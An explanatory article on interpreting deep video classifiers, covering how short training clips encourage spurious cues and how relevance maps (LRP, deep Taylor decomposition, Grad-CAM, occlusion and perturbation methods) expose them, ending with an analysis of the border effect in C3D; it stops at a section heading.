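# Explaining deep video classifiers: spurious cues in clip-based training and how relevance maps expose them

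## Short training clips and spurious cues

A video classifier assigns a label to a video, such as "tumbling" or "whitewater kayaking". Nearly all current ones are deep neural networks, which learn from many labelled videos instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers train the network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The trained network can be accurate and still rely on something that no person would accept as evidence, such as the colour of the floor. An accuracy figure does not reveal this, so researchers compute relevance maps, which score each pixel of each frame by its contribution to the network's output, or they alter the video and measure how the output changes. Video needs separate treatment because most of these networks receive it in very short clips.

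### What a video classifier takes in and puts out

A video classifier takes a video as a block of numbers. The video is a sequence of frames, and each frame is a grid of pixels with three colour values per pixel. Korbar, Tran and Torresani (2019), in *SCSampler*, write the classifier as a function f that takes F frames of height H and width W, or F × 3 × H × W numbers, and returns C numbers between 0 and 1, one probability per class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced a much-studied example, C3D, in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. Its input is 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 602,112 numbers. They trained it on Sports-1M, a collection of about 1.1 million sports videos in 487 classes, so this version returns 487 probabilities.

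The "3D" refers to the network's basic operation. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the input; at each position it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. In a 2D convolution the kernel moves only across the width and height of the picture. It can take in several frames at once, but then the sum runs over all of them together:

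out(x, y) = Σ w(t, i, j) · v(t, x+i, y+j), summed over every frame t and every kernel position i, j.

The result is one flat image with no time axis, and later layers cannot compare earlier with later. A 3D kernel covers only a few frames and moves along time as well:

out(t, x, y) = Σ w(s, i, j) · v(t+s, x+i, y+j), summed over the kernel positions s, i, j.

This output is again a block with a time axis. For instance, a kernel with weight −1 on one frame and +1 on the next gives zero for a still picture and a nonzero response wherever the brightness changes. The next layer can then track where that response moves.

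Tran and colleagues trained networks on UCF101, a set of short videos of 101 actions, varying only how many frames the kernels span. Kernels one frame deep, which amount to 2D convolutions on separate frames, did worst. Kernels three frames deep did best among the networks that used the same depth in every layer. The networks differed in size by less than 0.3 percent, so size is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from the time axis, but not whether a given prediction rests on motion.

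### Why the clips are short

Video classifiers are trained on short clips mainly because of memory limits. Korbar and colleagues explain that designers limit the input to a handful of seconds at most so that training and testing fit on the hardware. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) add that a smaller input allows more training iterations, so the network learns the difficult structure of the problem sooner.

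From here on, a clip is the short run of frames that the model receives as one input. Sixteen consecutive frames at 30 frames a second last 0.53 seconds. The average Sports-1M video lasts 5 minutes and 36 seconds, which at the same rate is about 10,000 frames, or some 379 million numbers at C3D's resolution. A 16-frame clip is about 1/630 of that. A clip covers more time if the engineer skips frames. The step size is the distance between successive clip frames, counted in frames of the original video, and with a step size of 2, 16 frames span about a second.

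Training uses only a sample of these clips. For Sports-1M, Tran and colleagues took five random two-second segments from every training video and drew their 16-frame inputs from those, so even the five segments together cover about 3 percent of an average video. To label a whole video, they averaged the predictions for ten random clips, which raised C3D's accuracy from 44.9 percent on single clips to 60.0 percent on videos. In *Beyond Short Snippets*, Ng, Hausknecht and colleagues (2015) sampled one frame per second, so that 120 frames span two minutes. Their method scored 70.8 percent on single 120-frame inputs and 72.4 percent on whole videos. The two networks differ in more than input length, and Tran and colleagues call the figures not directly comparable, but the smaller gap with longer inputs fits the idea that half a second of video is often too little to identify the class.

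Some 3D networks still take short inputs. Rasras et al. (2026), in *Effects of Different Attention Mechanisms Applied on 3D Models in Video Classification*, use at most 48 frames. Large vision-language models instead sample frames spread out over time. The evaluation in *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset of specialised actions, used one frame per second for the GPT and Gemini models and two for Qwen3-VL. This sampling can cover a long video, but it can miss a quick action that falls between two frames. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) tests this risk by varying the sampling rate. Going from two to four frames per second raised its base model's accuracy on the MotionBench benchmark by about one percentage point.

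### The assumption that every clip carries the label

Annotators label videos, but the network trains on clips, so engineers copy each video's label onto every clip cut from it. Korbar and colleagues, who trained a small network this way, point out that this assumes every clip shows the action. Anders and colleagues call the assumption "locality of the label information" and consider it often false.

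A video's label does not fit a training clip when the evidence for that label lies elsewhere in the video. *UntrimmedNets for Weakly Supervised Action Recognition and Detection* (2017) notes that the action may occupy only small parts of a long unedited video. Korbar and colleagues built a fast network that ranks a video's clips by how useful they are for classification. The lowest-ranked clips tended to be television interviews and static shots of scoreboards. If a tennis video includes an interview with a player, clip training treats half a second of that interview as an example of "tennis".

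In the same experiments, the strongest classifier reached 77.0 percent accuracy on Sports-1M with its predictions averaged over all clips of a video, and 84.0 percent with only the ten top-ranked clips. With the ten clips on which it scored the true class highest, it reached 92.6 percent, an upper bound that is unreachable in practice because choosing those clips requires knowing the true class. On Kinetics, whose videos last about ten seconds, selecting clips raised the accuracy of a classifier of the same design from 78.8 to 80.2 percent. A much smaller gain is expected there, because more of each video shows the action. These accuracies were all measured at test time, so they are only indirect evidence about the training labels. *HFS-TriNet* (2026), on prostate cancer in ultrasound videos, reports a direct count. Random sampling produced clips of pure background in 26.1 percent of cases,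 and a sampling scheme adapted to the length of the video cut this to 2.9 percent.

The assumption also fails when the evidence spans more time than the clip. Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023), in *EgoSchema*, measure this span with the "temporal certificate", the length of video a person must watch to be convinced that a label is correct. They group tasks by certificates of about 1, 10 and 100 seconds. A 16-frame clip at 30 frames a second lasts only about half a second, too short even for the one-second group. Their question-answering benchmark, also called EgoSchema, has a median certificate of about 100 seconds.

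Even short everyday actions can be impossible to identify from a single clip. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) describes a model that classified a person's handling of an object and a backpack as genuine when it was pretence, because the model had missed the moment when the person took the object out again. No viewer could tell the two apart in a clip that ends before that moment. Only a longer input contains the difference, so choosing better clips or averaging over more of them does not help. The survey *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks trained on more frames outperformed C3D.

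### What clip training rewards

When a training clip does not show the action, training still penalises the network for a wrong answer, and the network can lower the penalty only by using something else in the clip. The setting, such as a pool, court, ring or snow, is usually visible.

A hypothetical example shows how much short clips can favour a spurious cue. Suppose a network must separate swimming from tennis, with equally many clips of each, and a stroke is visible in 40 percent of the clips. A rule that recognises strokes perfectly and guesses when it sees none is right in 70 percent of the clips: the 40 percent with a stroke and half of the remaining 60. A rule that only checks for water might be right in 95 percent. On whole videos, the stroke rule would make no mistakes, because every video contains a stroke. Cutting the videos into clips therefore lowers the stroke rule's accuracy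 by 30 points and barely changes the water rule's. A network can combine the two rules, but in most clips only checking for water helps.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that models tend to pick up an unintended feature when the intended one is noisier in the training data, and also when the unintended one is easier to learn. Water satisfies both conditions, since a single frame is enough to detect it. How a dataset is put together can add to the effect. UCF101 is divided into 25 groups, and *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) describes the videos within a group as sharing background and camera viewpoint. If videos from one group were in both the training and the test set, a network could classify the test videos correctly by recognising the background.

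A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it, so it fails as a predictor when the setting changes. *Navigating Shortcuts* similarly calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation holds without exception in the data. The same feature can therefore be spurious for one task and relevant for another. Water, for example, is spurious for recognising swimming but relevant for recognising places. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between swimming and water, from those that arise from the way the data was collected, for example if all the tennis videos came from one broadcaster with a logo in the corner.

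A shortcut is a decision rule a model learns that relies on a spurious cue. Spurious cues are properties of the data, so even a dataset full of them does not prove that a particular model uses them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Benchmarks miss shortcuts because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cues.

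### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known shortcut found with relevance maps comes from still images. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes a statistical summary of small image patches and scores it. On the class "horse", the two had nearly equal average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images first), with 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector model.

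Bach and colleagues then traced each score back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the model layer by layer. The relevance lay on the horse for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector model almost all of it lay in the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag. PASCAL VOC's creators had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the horse pictures very often carried such a tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) put the share at about one fifth in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

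They also cut the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The model also used cues other than the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps for all horse images by similarity, they found four patterns: relevance on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, and on the tag in wide ones. They used the same analysis to find a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. For "aeroplane", the network used the padding that engineers had added at the edges to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. People had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected the network's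 maps for all 20 classes by eye.

### Three claims about a region

It is tempting to read a map with relevance on the horse as proof that the model recognises horses. That runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Location: the model's relevance falls on a certain region.
2. Dependence: the model's output depends on that region.
3. Cue: what the model uses in that region is the cue that people expect.

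By itself, a relevance map supports only the location claim. Showing that the answer depends on the region requires an intervention, such as cutting out the tag. Even where the location claim holds, the answer may not depend on the region, because the method behind the map may be at fault or the rest of the picture may be enough to produce the same answer. Supporting the cue claim requires an intervention that changes one property of the region and keeps the others. The Ferrari example came close to this, because the tag was moved to a picture with no horse, stable or meadow, and the classifier still answered "horse". The map also highlighted a place where no one expected evidence, which made the error easy to notice.

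A spurious cue is harder to detect when the relevance map highlights the region where the action takes place. A classifier for "hammering", for example, might place relevance on the carpenter's hand and the hammer, and its score might collapse when the hand is blurred, confirming that the model depends on that region. But suppose all the hammering videos in the training set came from one workshop where everyone wears orange gloves, and the model has learned to respond to orange in the middle of the picture. A sharper map would not expose this, because the colour of the glove and the movement of the hand occupy the same pixels. Testing the model on new videos would expose it, using one of the same carpenter hammering with bare hands and one of a painter working in orange gloves. If the "hammering" score drops for the bare-handed carpenter and rises for the gloved painter, the model relies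 on the gloves.

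## How relevance maps for video are computed

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) revealed the copyright tag in the horse pictures by tracing the classifier's score back to the pixels. The same idea works for a clip, but the score must be divided over time as well as over the picture. Other methods cover or blur parts of the clip and measure how the score changes, without looking inside the network. These methods measure different things, so two maps of the same prediction can differ even when neither is wrong.

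### Dividing the score among pixels and frames

LRP takes the network's output for one class and divides it among the pixels. For a video, Anders and colleagues write this as

f(x) = Σ R(p, t), summed over every pixel p and every frame t.

For a clip x, f(x) is the score of the class and R(p, t) is the relevance of pixel p in frame t. The relevance of a frame, R(t), is the sum of the relevance of its pixels. The frame's relevance share is R(t) divided by the total over all frames. If the relevance in a 16-frame clip adds up to the class score of 8, and the pixels of the fifth frame account for 2, that frame has a share of 25 percent, four times what an even split would give it.

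Many maps satisfy this equation, including useless ones. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples: a map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and a map that puts the whole score on the first pixel. Both add up to the right total and contain no negative values. Whether a map shows what the network used depends on the rules for dividing the score, so a correct total is not evidence that it does.

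### Passing relevance down the network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the networks for which Montavon and colleagues derived their rules, the neuron then replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is an input to the next layer.

LRP works backward through the layers. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up the amounts it receives. Since every neuron passes on exactly what it received, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

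Anders and colleagues took their rules from deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which derives LRP rules mathematically. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, neuron j gives neuron i the amount

R(i←j) = R(j) · a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ a_k w_kj⁺, summed over every neuron k that feeds j.

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_ij⁺ is the weight between i and j if positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 1, weights 2, 1 and −3, and no bias has products 2, 2 and −3, so its output is 1. The rule keeps only the positive products, 2 and 2, and divides the neuron's relevance in that proportion. If the layers above give the neuron a relevance of 6, the inputs receive 3, 3 and 0.

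A pooling layer condenses a group of neighbouring activations into one number, often their maximum. The relevance of that number is divided among the activations in proportion to their size. Activations of 3 and 1 receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, even if the layer passed on only the 3. Montavon and colleagues justify this by treating every kind of pooling as a sum multiplied by a factor, which they hold constant.

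Pixels need a rule of their own, because their values can be negative after preprocessing and because a dark pixel can be evidence too. Let l_i be the lowest value that pixel i can take, h_i the highest, and w_ij⁻ the negative part of the weight. In the first layer, the pixel's share of the relevance is then proportional to

a_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻.

Suppose the three inputs above were pixels with values from 0 to 2. The amounts would be 2, 2 and 3, so the third pixel would now receive the most relevance, three sevenths of the total. At full brightness this pixel would contribute −6 to the neuron. Because it is darker, it contributes only −3, and the rule counts the difference as support for the neuron's activation.

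In a 3D convolution, the neurons that feed neuron j lie in several successive frames, so the same division also carries relevance along the time axis to individual frames. In practice, a little relevance may not reach the pixels, because positive biases raise the score without coming from any pixel. Montavon and colleagues treat these biases as extra inputs that receive relevance, so that part of the score does not appear in the map.

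### Where the rules come from

Montavon and colleagues describe the choice among the earlier LRP rules as mainly heuristic. They derive their own rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus the slope times the distance. They choose a reference point where the function is zero. For a picture of a building, this could be the same picture with the building blurred. Each pixel's relevance is the difference between its values in the two pictures, multiplied by the slope for that pixel.

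Searching for such a picture for a whole network is slow and can fail. DTD instead expands each neuron separately, because a zero is easy to find for a single neuron. In the worked example, the method keeps the third input fixed and scales down the two inputs with positive weights until the output reaches zero. The inputs are then 0.75, 1.5 and 1, and the output is 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 0. The inputs have moved by 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same values the positive-part rule assigns. The third input gets no relevance because its value is unchanged at the reference point.

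Changing the reference point changes the map. For inputs that may take any value, Montavon and colleagues use the nearest point in any direction where the neuron's output is zero, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The same neuron would then assign its inputs about 0.29, 0.07 and 0.64, with most of the relevance going to the input that receives none under the positive-part rule. DTD makes explicit a choice that is also present in LRP, since each map explains the score relative to a particular reference point. The derivation for deep networks also involves an approximation, because a neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it and Montavon and colleagues treat that influence as constant.

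### What made up the score and what would change it

Sensitivity analysis is older and simpler. It scores each pixel by the squared gradient of the output,

S(p, t) = (∂f / ∂x(p, t))².

The gradient states how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. For the worked neuron, the gradients are just the weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
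| Weight | 2 | 1 | −3 | |
| Value times weight | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Positive-part rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared gradient | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

The third input scores highest under sensitivity analysis and receives no relevance under the positive-part rule. Both results are correct, because sensitivity analysis measures how much a small change to each input would change the score, while the positive-part rule divides the score among the inputs that added to it. If the second input were 20 instead of 2, the output would be 19 and the positive-part rule would assign 91 percent of it to that input, but the squared gradients would still be 4, 1 and 9.

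Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers because changing those pixels could uncover more of the rooster and raise its score, even though the flowers are not evidence for a rooster. This is a serious drawback for someone looking for spurious cues, since a highlighted background may be something the network relies on or just something that blocks the view of the object.

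The positive-part rule hides evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues state that it assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. If a pool in the background lowers a clip's score for "tennis", the map can leave the pool blank, just as it would if the network had ignored the pool. Anders and colleagues use this rule for their sports maps, so a region that is blank in those maps may still have influenced the score.

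Other LRP rules keep the sign of each contribution. The simplest divides relevance in proportion to the full products, which gives 2, 2 and −3 for the neuron in the worked example. The alpha-beta rule weights positive and negative contributions separately, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron assigns 1, 1 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule becomes the positive-part rule. Samek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of signed maps with a text that a network had correctly classified as medicine. LRP gave positive relevance to "sickness" and "discomfort" but negative relevance to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which were evidence for the topic of space. Sensitivity analysis cannot make this distinction, because squaring removes the sign.

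### The first relevance maps for video

Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply LRP to video, in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*. They used it on a Fisher vector classifier rather than a neural network. Bach and colleagues had found the copyright-tag shortcut in the same type of model.

The classifier used motion vectors instead of pixels. For many frames, compressed video files save space by storing these vectors, which describe how small blocks of the picture have moved relative to another frame. Using them takes little computation because the computer has to decode only part of the file. LRP then passed the classifier's score back through every step of the processing to the blocks. The videos came from HMDB51, a dataset of human actions.

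Samek and colleagues describe the map for a video that the model correctly classified as "sit-up". Most of the relevance fell on the blocks around the person's upper body, and it was higher in the frames where the person moved up or down. Srinivasan and colleagues report that in many videos a few frames contributed most of the score.

The sit-up map supports the claim that the relevance lies on the upper body, as people expect, but it does not show that the model distinguishes a sit-up from other upper-body movements. A classifier that receives only motion vectors cannot use the colour of the mat or a logo in the corner. If the camera stands still, the moving body is almost the only thing in its input, so a map can highlight little else.

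Anders and colleagues then used deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) to analyze a neural network for video, which they believe was the first such analysis. Selective relevance, a later method for separating motion from still appearance in a relevance map, is also based on DTD.

### Why Grad-CAM maps are coarse

Grad-CAM stops at an intermediate layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place and time. Let A_k(t, x, y) be the value of feature map k at time t and position (x, y), and let Z be the number of values in the map. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map, the average gradient of the class score over that map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

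α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂f / ∂A_k(t, x, y), summed over t, x and y

G(t, x, y) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(t, x, y)), summed over k.

A Grad-CAM map has the resolution of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, where pooling has already shrunk the clip considerably. In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues fed their networks clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. The map had one step in time and four by four positions in space, so each value covered 28 by 28 pixels across all 16 frames. Software enlarges such a map to the size of the clip, which makes it look smooth but adds no information.

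A Grad-CAM map with a single time step cannot show whether the first or the last frame mattered, and a map with two is only slightly better. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues obtained only two different Grad-CAM maps for 16 frames from their 3D network, and they left the method out of their test of locating actions in time. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so like the positive-part rule, it hides evidence against the class.

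### Covering and blurring parts of the video

Occlusion maps require no access to the network's internals. A researcher covers one region of the clip, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this for many regions gives a map. In a video, a fixed block soon stops covering a moving object, so Uchiyama and colleagues let the covered region follow the movement. They placed 196 points on the first frame, tracked them through the clip with optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames), and covered a square of 16 by 16 pixels around each point. They also covered regions with similar movements together, so that one mask could hide most of a person.

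Covering regions one at a time can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a clip shows two swimmers and either is enough for the label, covering one barely changes the score, so both look unimportant. LRP can instead divide the score between the swimmers. In one photograph that Montavon and colleagues tested, its map marked both frogs.

Perturbation methods search for the best mask instead of trying regions one by one. Li and colleagues call theirs STEP. It looks for the part of the clip that keeps the class score as high as possible when everything else is blurred:

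maximise f(M · x + (1 − M) · blur(x)), where M may keep only a fixed fraction of the clip.

The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, where 1 means sharp and 0 means blurred. The search starts from an initial mask and improves it step by step using gradients. Li and colleagues also used this kind of search to compare two networks on a subset of UCF101. The 3D network needed 17 percent of the clip to keep its score, and the network that processes frames one after another needed 28 percent.

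The search may also find a scattered pattern of sharp and blurred spots that triggers the class, even though no person would recognise anything in it. STEP counters this by rewarding masks whose kept pixels form compact regions in space and time. In the 3D network, this raised the share of clips in which the highest-scored frame fell inside the annotated action from 34 to 47 percent. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the method. The increase shows that the maps agree more closely with human annotation, but not that they are more faithful to the classifier.

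### What it means for part of a video to be absent

A classifier needs a complete block of numbers as input, so removing a region always means replacing its values with others. The choice of replacement affects the result.

- **Grey or black:** A uniform patch removes colour, texture and movement. It may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may then fall because of the patch itself.
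- **Blurred:** Blurring removes detail but keeps the rough layout and colours. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, prefer it because the clip stays closer to the training data. But a blurred pool is still blue. If a network recognises swimming by the colour of the water, blurring the water may leave the score unchanged and make the shortcut look harmless.
- **Sampled from the surroundings:** One of the variants that Uchiyama and colleagues tested fills the gap with values typical of the neighbouring area. This avoids a conspicuous patch, but pool water would replace pool water.
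- **Frozen:** Vasu and colleagues replace a whole frame with a copy of the nearest frame that their mask keeps. This removes the movement and leaves the appearance of the scene largely intact. They reject shuffling the frames because it creates movements that never took place.

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut should therefore choose a replacement that removes it. Freezing the video, for instance, tests whether the classifier relies on movement but reveals little about whether it relies on the colour of the floor.

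### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers can also use the same replacements to check maps. In a deletion test, a researcher ranks the pixels or frames by relevance, removes the highest-scored ones first and records the class score after every step. The usual summary is the area under the curve of the score against the fraction removed. If the map gives the highest relevance to the pixels or frames the network relies on, the score falls quickly and the area is small. Suppose a clip starts with a score of 0.9 and the researcher removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, the score falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.23. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55.

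An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred clip and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a large area under the score curve indicates a good relevance map. Researchers can also apply the deletion and insertion tests to time alone. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) does this for networks that find where an action starts and ends, removing or restoring time steps of the input in order of relevance.

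Samek and colleagues used a form of deletion to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis on 5,040 photographs, replacing patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. The score fell much faster when they followed the LRP ranking. For video, Uchiyama and colleagues compared several methods on 3,783 test videos from UCF101. These are their results for one 3D network:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
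|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.203 | 0.656 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion with fixed blocks | 0.149 | 0.631 | 4.76 |
| STEP | 0.145 | 0.555 | 18.71 |
| Occlusion that follows movement | 0.155 | 0.671 | 0.73 |

STEP has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Uchiyama and colleagues explain that maps that pick out individual important pixels do better on deletion, while maps with connected regions do better on insertion. Neither score alone is therefore a good basis for calling one map more faithful than another.

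Vasu and colleagues add that insertion favours large masks, because a mask that keeps more of the clip preserves the score for longer. On first-person videos from the EGTEA Gaze+ dataset, a single mask that kept 20 percent of the pixels had an insertion score of 0.81. Their own method, which uses separate masks for appearance and motion, kept 12 percent and scored 0.75. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.27 against the single mask's 0.43. They prove the effect of size only under idealised conditions, and the argument favours their own method, which does worse on insertion. Their deletion test for frames also uses the same freezing they used to optimise their masks, which may give them an advantage.

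### Methods for video transformers

Most of these methods date from the period of convolutional networks. Many newer video classifiers are transformers, which cut the clip into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. Methods that only alter the input are the easiest to apply to transformers. Vasu and colleagues ran STEP and a related perturbation method on the video transformer TimeSformer without changing the network. On EGTEA Gaze+, the deletion score for appearance was 0.41 for STEP and 0.20 for their own method.

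LRP needs more adaptation for transformers, because its positive-part rule assumes that neurons never output negative values, and attention multiplies activations by each other. It is still used as a baseline for image transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches in both increasing and decreasing order of relevance and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where higher is better. On ImageNet photographs, LRP scored 0.34 and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.27. The best method scored 0.38.

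In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) cite attention rollout and STAA as methods for video transformers. STAA computes importance in space and time from a single run of the network. Chefer-T is another attention-based map. Trędowicz and colleagues caution that attention weights alone do not necessarily give a faithful explanation. Their own method, READ, is for state-space models, which process a video as a sequence and carry information forward in a running memory. MambaLRP, a variant of LRP, is for the same kind of model. Trędowicz and colleagues compare READ with two baselines: Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual clip.

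## The sports classifier that favoured the ends of its clips

Anders and colleagues explained the predictions of C3D, a 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames at a time, and found that the first and last frames of a clip received, on average, more than twice as much relevance as the middle frames. They named this the border effect and attributed it to the shortness of the clips. The pattern is well supported because it appears in two kinds of map and is absent from an untrained network, but their explanation is less certain because other causes could produce the same pattern.

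### What the maps showed

The network, C3D, had been trained on Sports-1M to distinguish 487 sports. Anders and colleagues kept its weights unchanged, took 16-frame clips from 1,000 test videos and explained the predictions with deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). For comparison, they also made maps with sensitivity analysis, and DTD maps of an untrained network with the same layers.

Their main example is a clip that the network labelled "Tumbling". The DTD map marks the person's hands, most strongly when they touch the trampoline, and leaves the trees in the background blank. Sensitivity analysis gives a noisier map of the same clip.

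The network may have used the trees even though they are blank in the map, because the positive-part rule hides evidence against the class. The map also can't separate the hands from the trampoline, because the two meet in the same pixels. If nearly all the tumbling videos in the training set contain a trampoline, the network could have learned to respond to the trampoline's surface. A clip of someone tumbling on grass, or of a trampoline with nobody on it, would test this.

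Anders and colleagues show four more clips, three of which the network misclassified. It labelled a demolition derby as carting, jōdō (a Japanese martial art with a staff) as kenjutsu (one with a sword), and mushing (dog-sled racing) as gridiron football. It labelled only the whitewater kayaking clip correctly. In the derby and jōdō clips, the relevance is visibly concentrated towards both ends. The final frames receive the most relevance in the derby, kayaking and mushing clips.

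### The border effect in numbers

To compare many videos, Anders and colleagues ignored where in the picture the relevance fell and kept only the relevance share of each frame. An even split would give every frame 1/16, or 0.0625. They averaged the shares over the videos and fitted two curves to the averages:

q(t) = Bt² + Ct + D

l(t) = Lt + A

Both are least-squares fits, so their coefficients minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the averaged shares. If B is positive, the first curve dips inside the clip and rises towards both ends, so Anders and colleagues use B as the strength of the border effect. The slope L of the straight line measures what they call the lookahead effect, a tendency for later frames to receive more relevance than earlier ones.

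The table gives their coefficients, together with the shares that follow from them for three frames:

| | DTD, trained | Sensitivity analysis, trained | DTD, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | −0.0005 |
| C | −0.0168 | −0.0322 | 0.0082 |
| D | 0.1085 | 0.1661 | 0.0389 |
| Share of frame 1 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.047 |
| Share of frame 8 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| Share of frame 16 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.042 |
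| L | 0.0007 | −0.0012 | −0.0002 |

For DTD on the trained network, the calculation is

q(1) = 0.0010 − 0.0168 + 0.1085 = 0.0927

q(8) = 0.0640 − 0.1344 + 0.1085 = 0.0381

q(16) = 0.2560 − 0.2688 + 0.1085 = 0.0957.

The end frames therefore each get about one and a half times an even share of the relevance, and frame 8 gets about 60 percent of an even share. On the same curve, the first two and last two frames together hold a little over a third of the relevance, and the middle four hold about a sixth. An even split would give each group a quarter.

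These shares are approximate because the published coefficients have only four decimals. The rounding error matters most for B, which the formula multiplies by 256 for the last frame. The 16 shares should add up to 1, but the rounded coefficients give 0.947. A value of 0.001035 for B, which also rounds to 0.0010, would bring the sum to 1 and raise the last frame's share to about 0.105.

The calculation also assumes that the frames are numbered from 1 to 16. Anders and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their two fits. With that numbering, the straight line that best fits the same shares has a slope of C + 17B, which is 0.0002 for DTD and agrees with the published 0.0007 within rounding. Numbering from 0 to 15 would give a slope of C + 15B, or −0.0018, and rounding could not account for the difference in sign.

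The fitted shares of frames 1 and 16 are both well above 0.0625, so both ends stand out. A positive B alone would not establish this, because the best parabola would also bend upwards if only the last frame had a high share and the other 15 were equal. The fitted shares are averages, and a particular clip can have its peak in the middle.

### What the untrained network rules out

A relevance map can be uneven for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. C3D's kernels are three frames deep, so three successive kernel positions cover a frame in the middle of the clip, but only two cover the first frame, because no frame comes before it. This happens in every convolutional layer, so the middle frames end up with more connections to the output.

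An untrained network has these connections but has not learned to classify sports. Its B is negative, and frame 8 gets a larger share than either end, so training reversed a bias towards the middle. If the border effect came from the arrangement of the layers, or from the way DTD passes relevance through them, it should appear in the untrained network too. Sensitivity analysis gives further support, because it uses a different calculation and produces an even larger B for the trained network.

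The control does not rule out an effect that needs both the architecture and trained weights, and padding could cause one. Tran and colleagues extend the input of each convolution in time so that the output has as many frames as the input, and the added values are normally zeros. In a still clip with brightness 5 everywhere, a kernel with weight −1 on one frame and +1 on the next gives −5 + 5 = 0 between any two real frames. At the start of the clip, where a zero comes before the first frame, it gives 0 + 5 = 5. A kernel with the opposite signs gives 5 at the end of the clip.

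Kernels that detect change would thus respond at the start and end of a clip even if nothing in it changes, and the relevance would go to the first and last frames. Tran and colleagues found that early layers of C3D respond to moving edges and to changes of shot. An untrained network would not show the effect, because random weights seldom cancel exactly when the frames are identical. Anders and colleagues did not test for it. One way to do so would be to pad with copies of the end frames instead of zeros and recompute the maps.

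### Clips that cover more time

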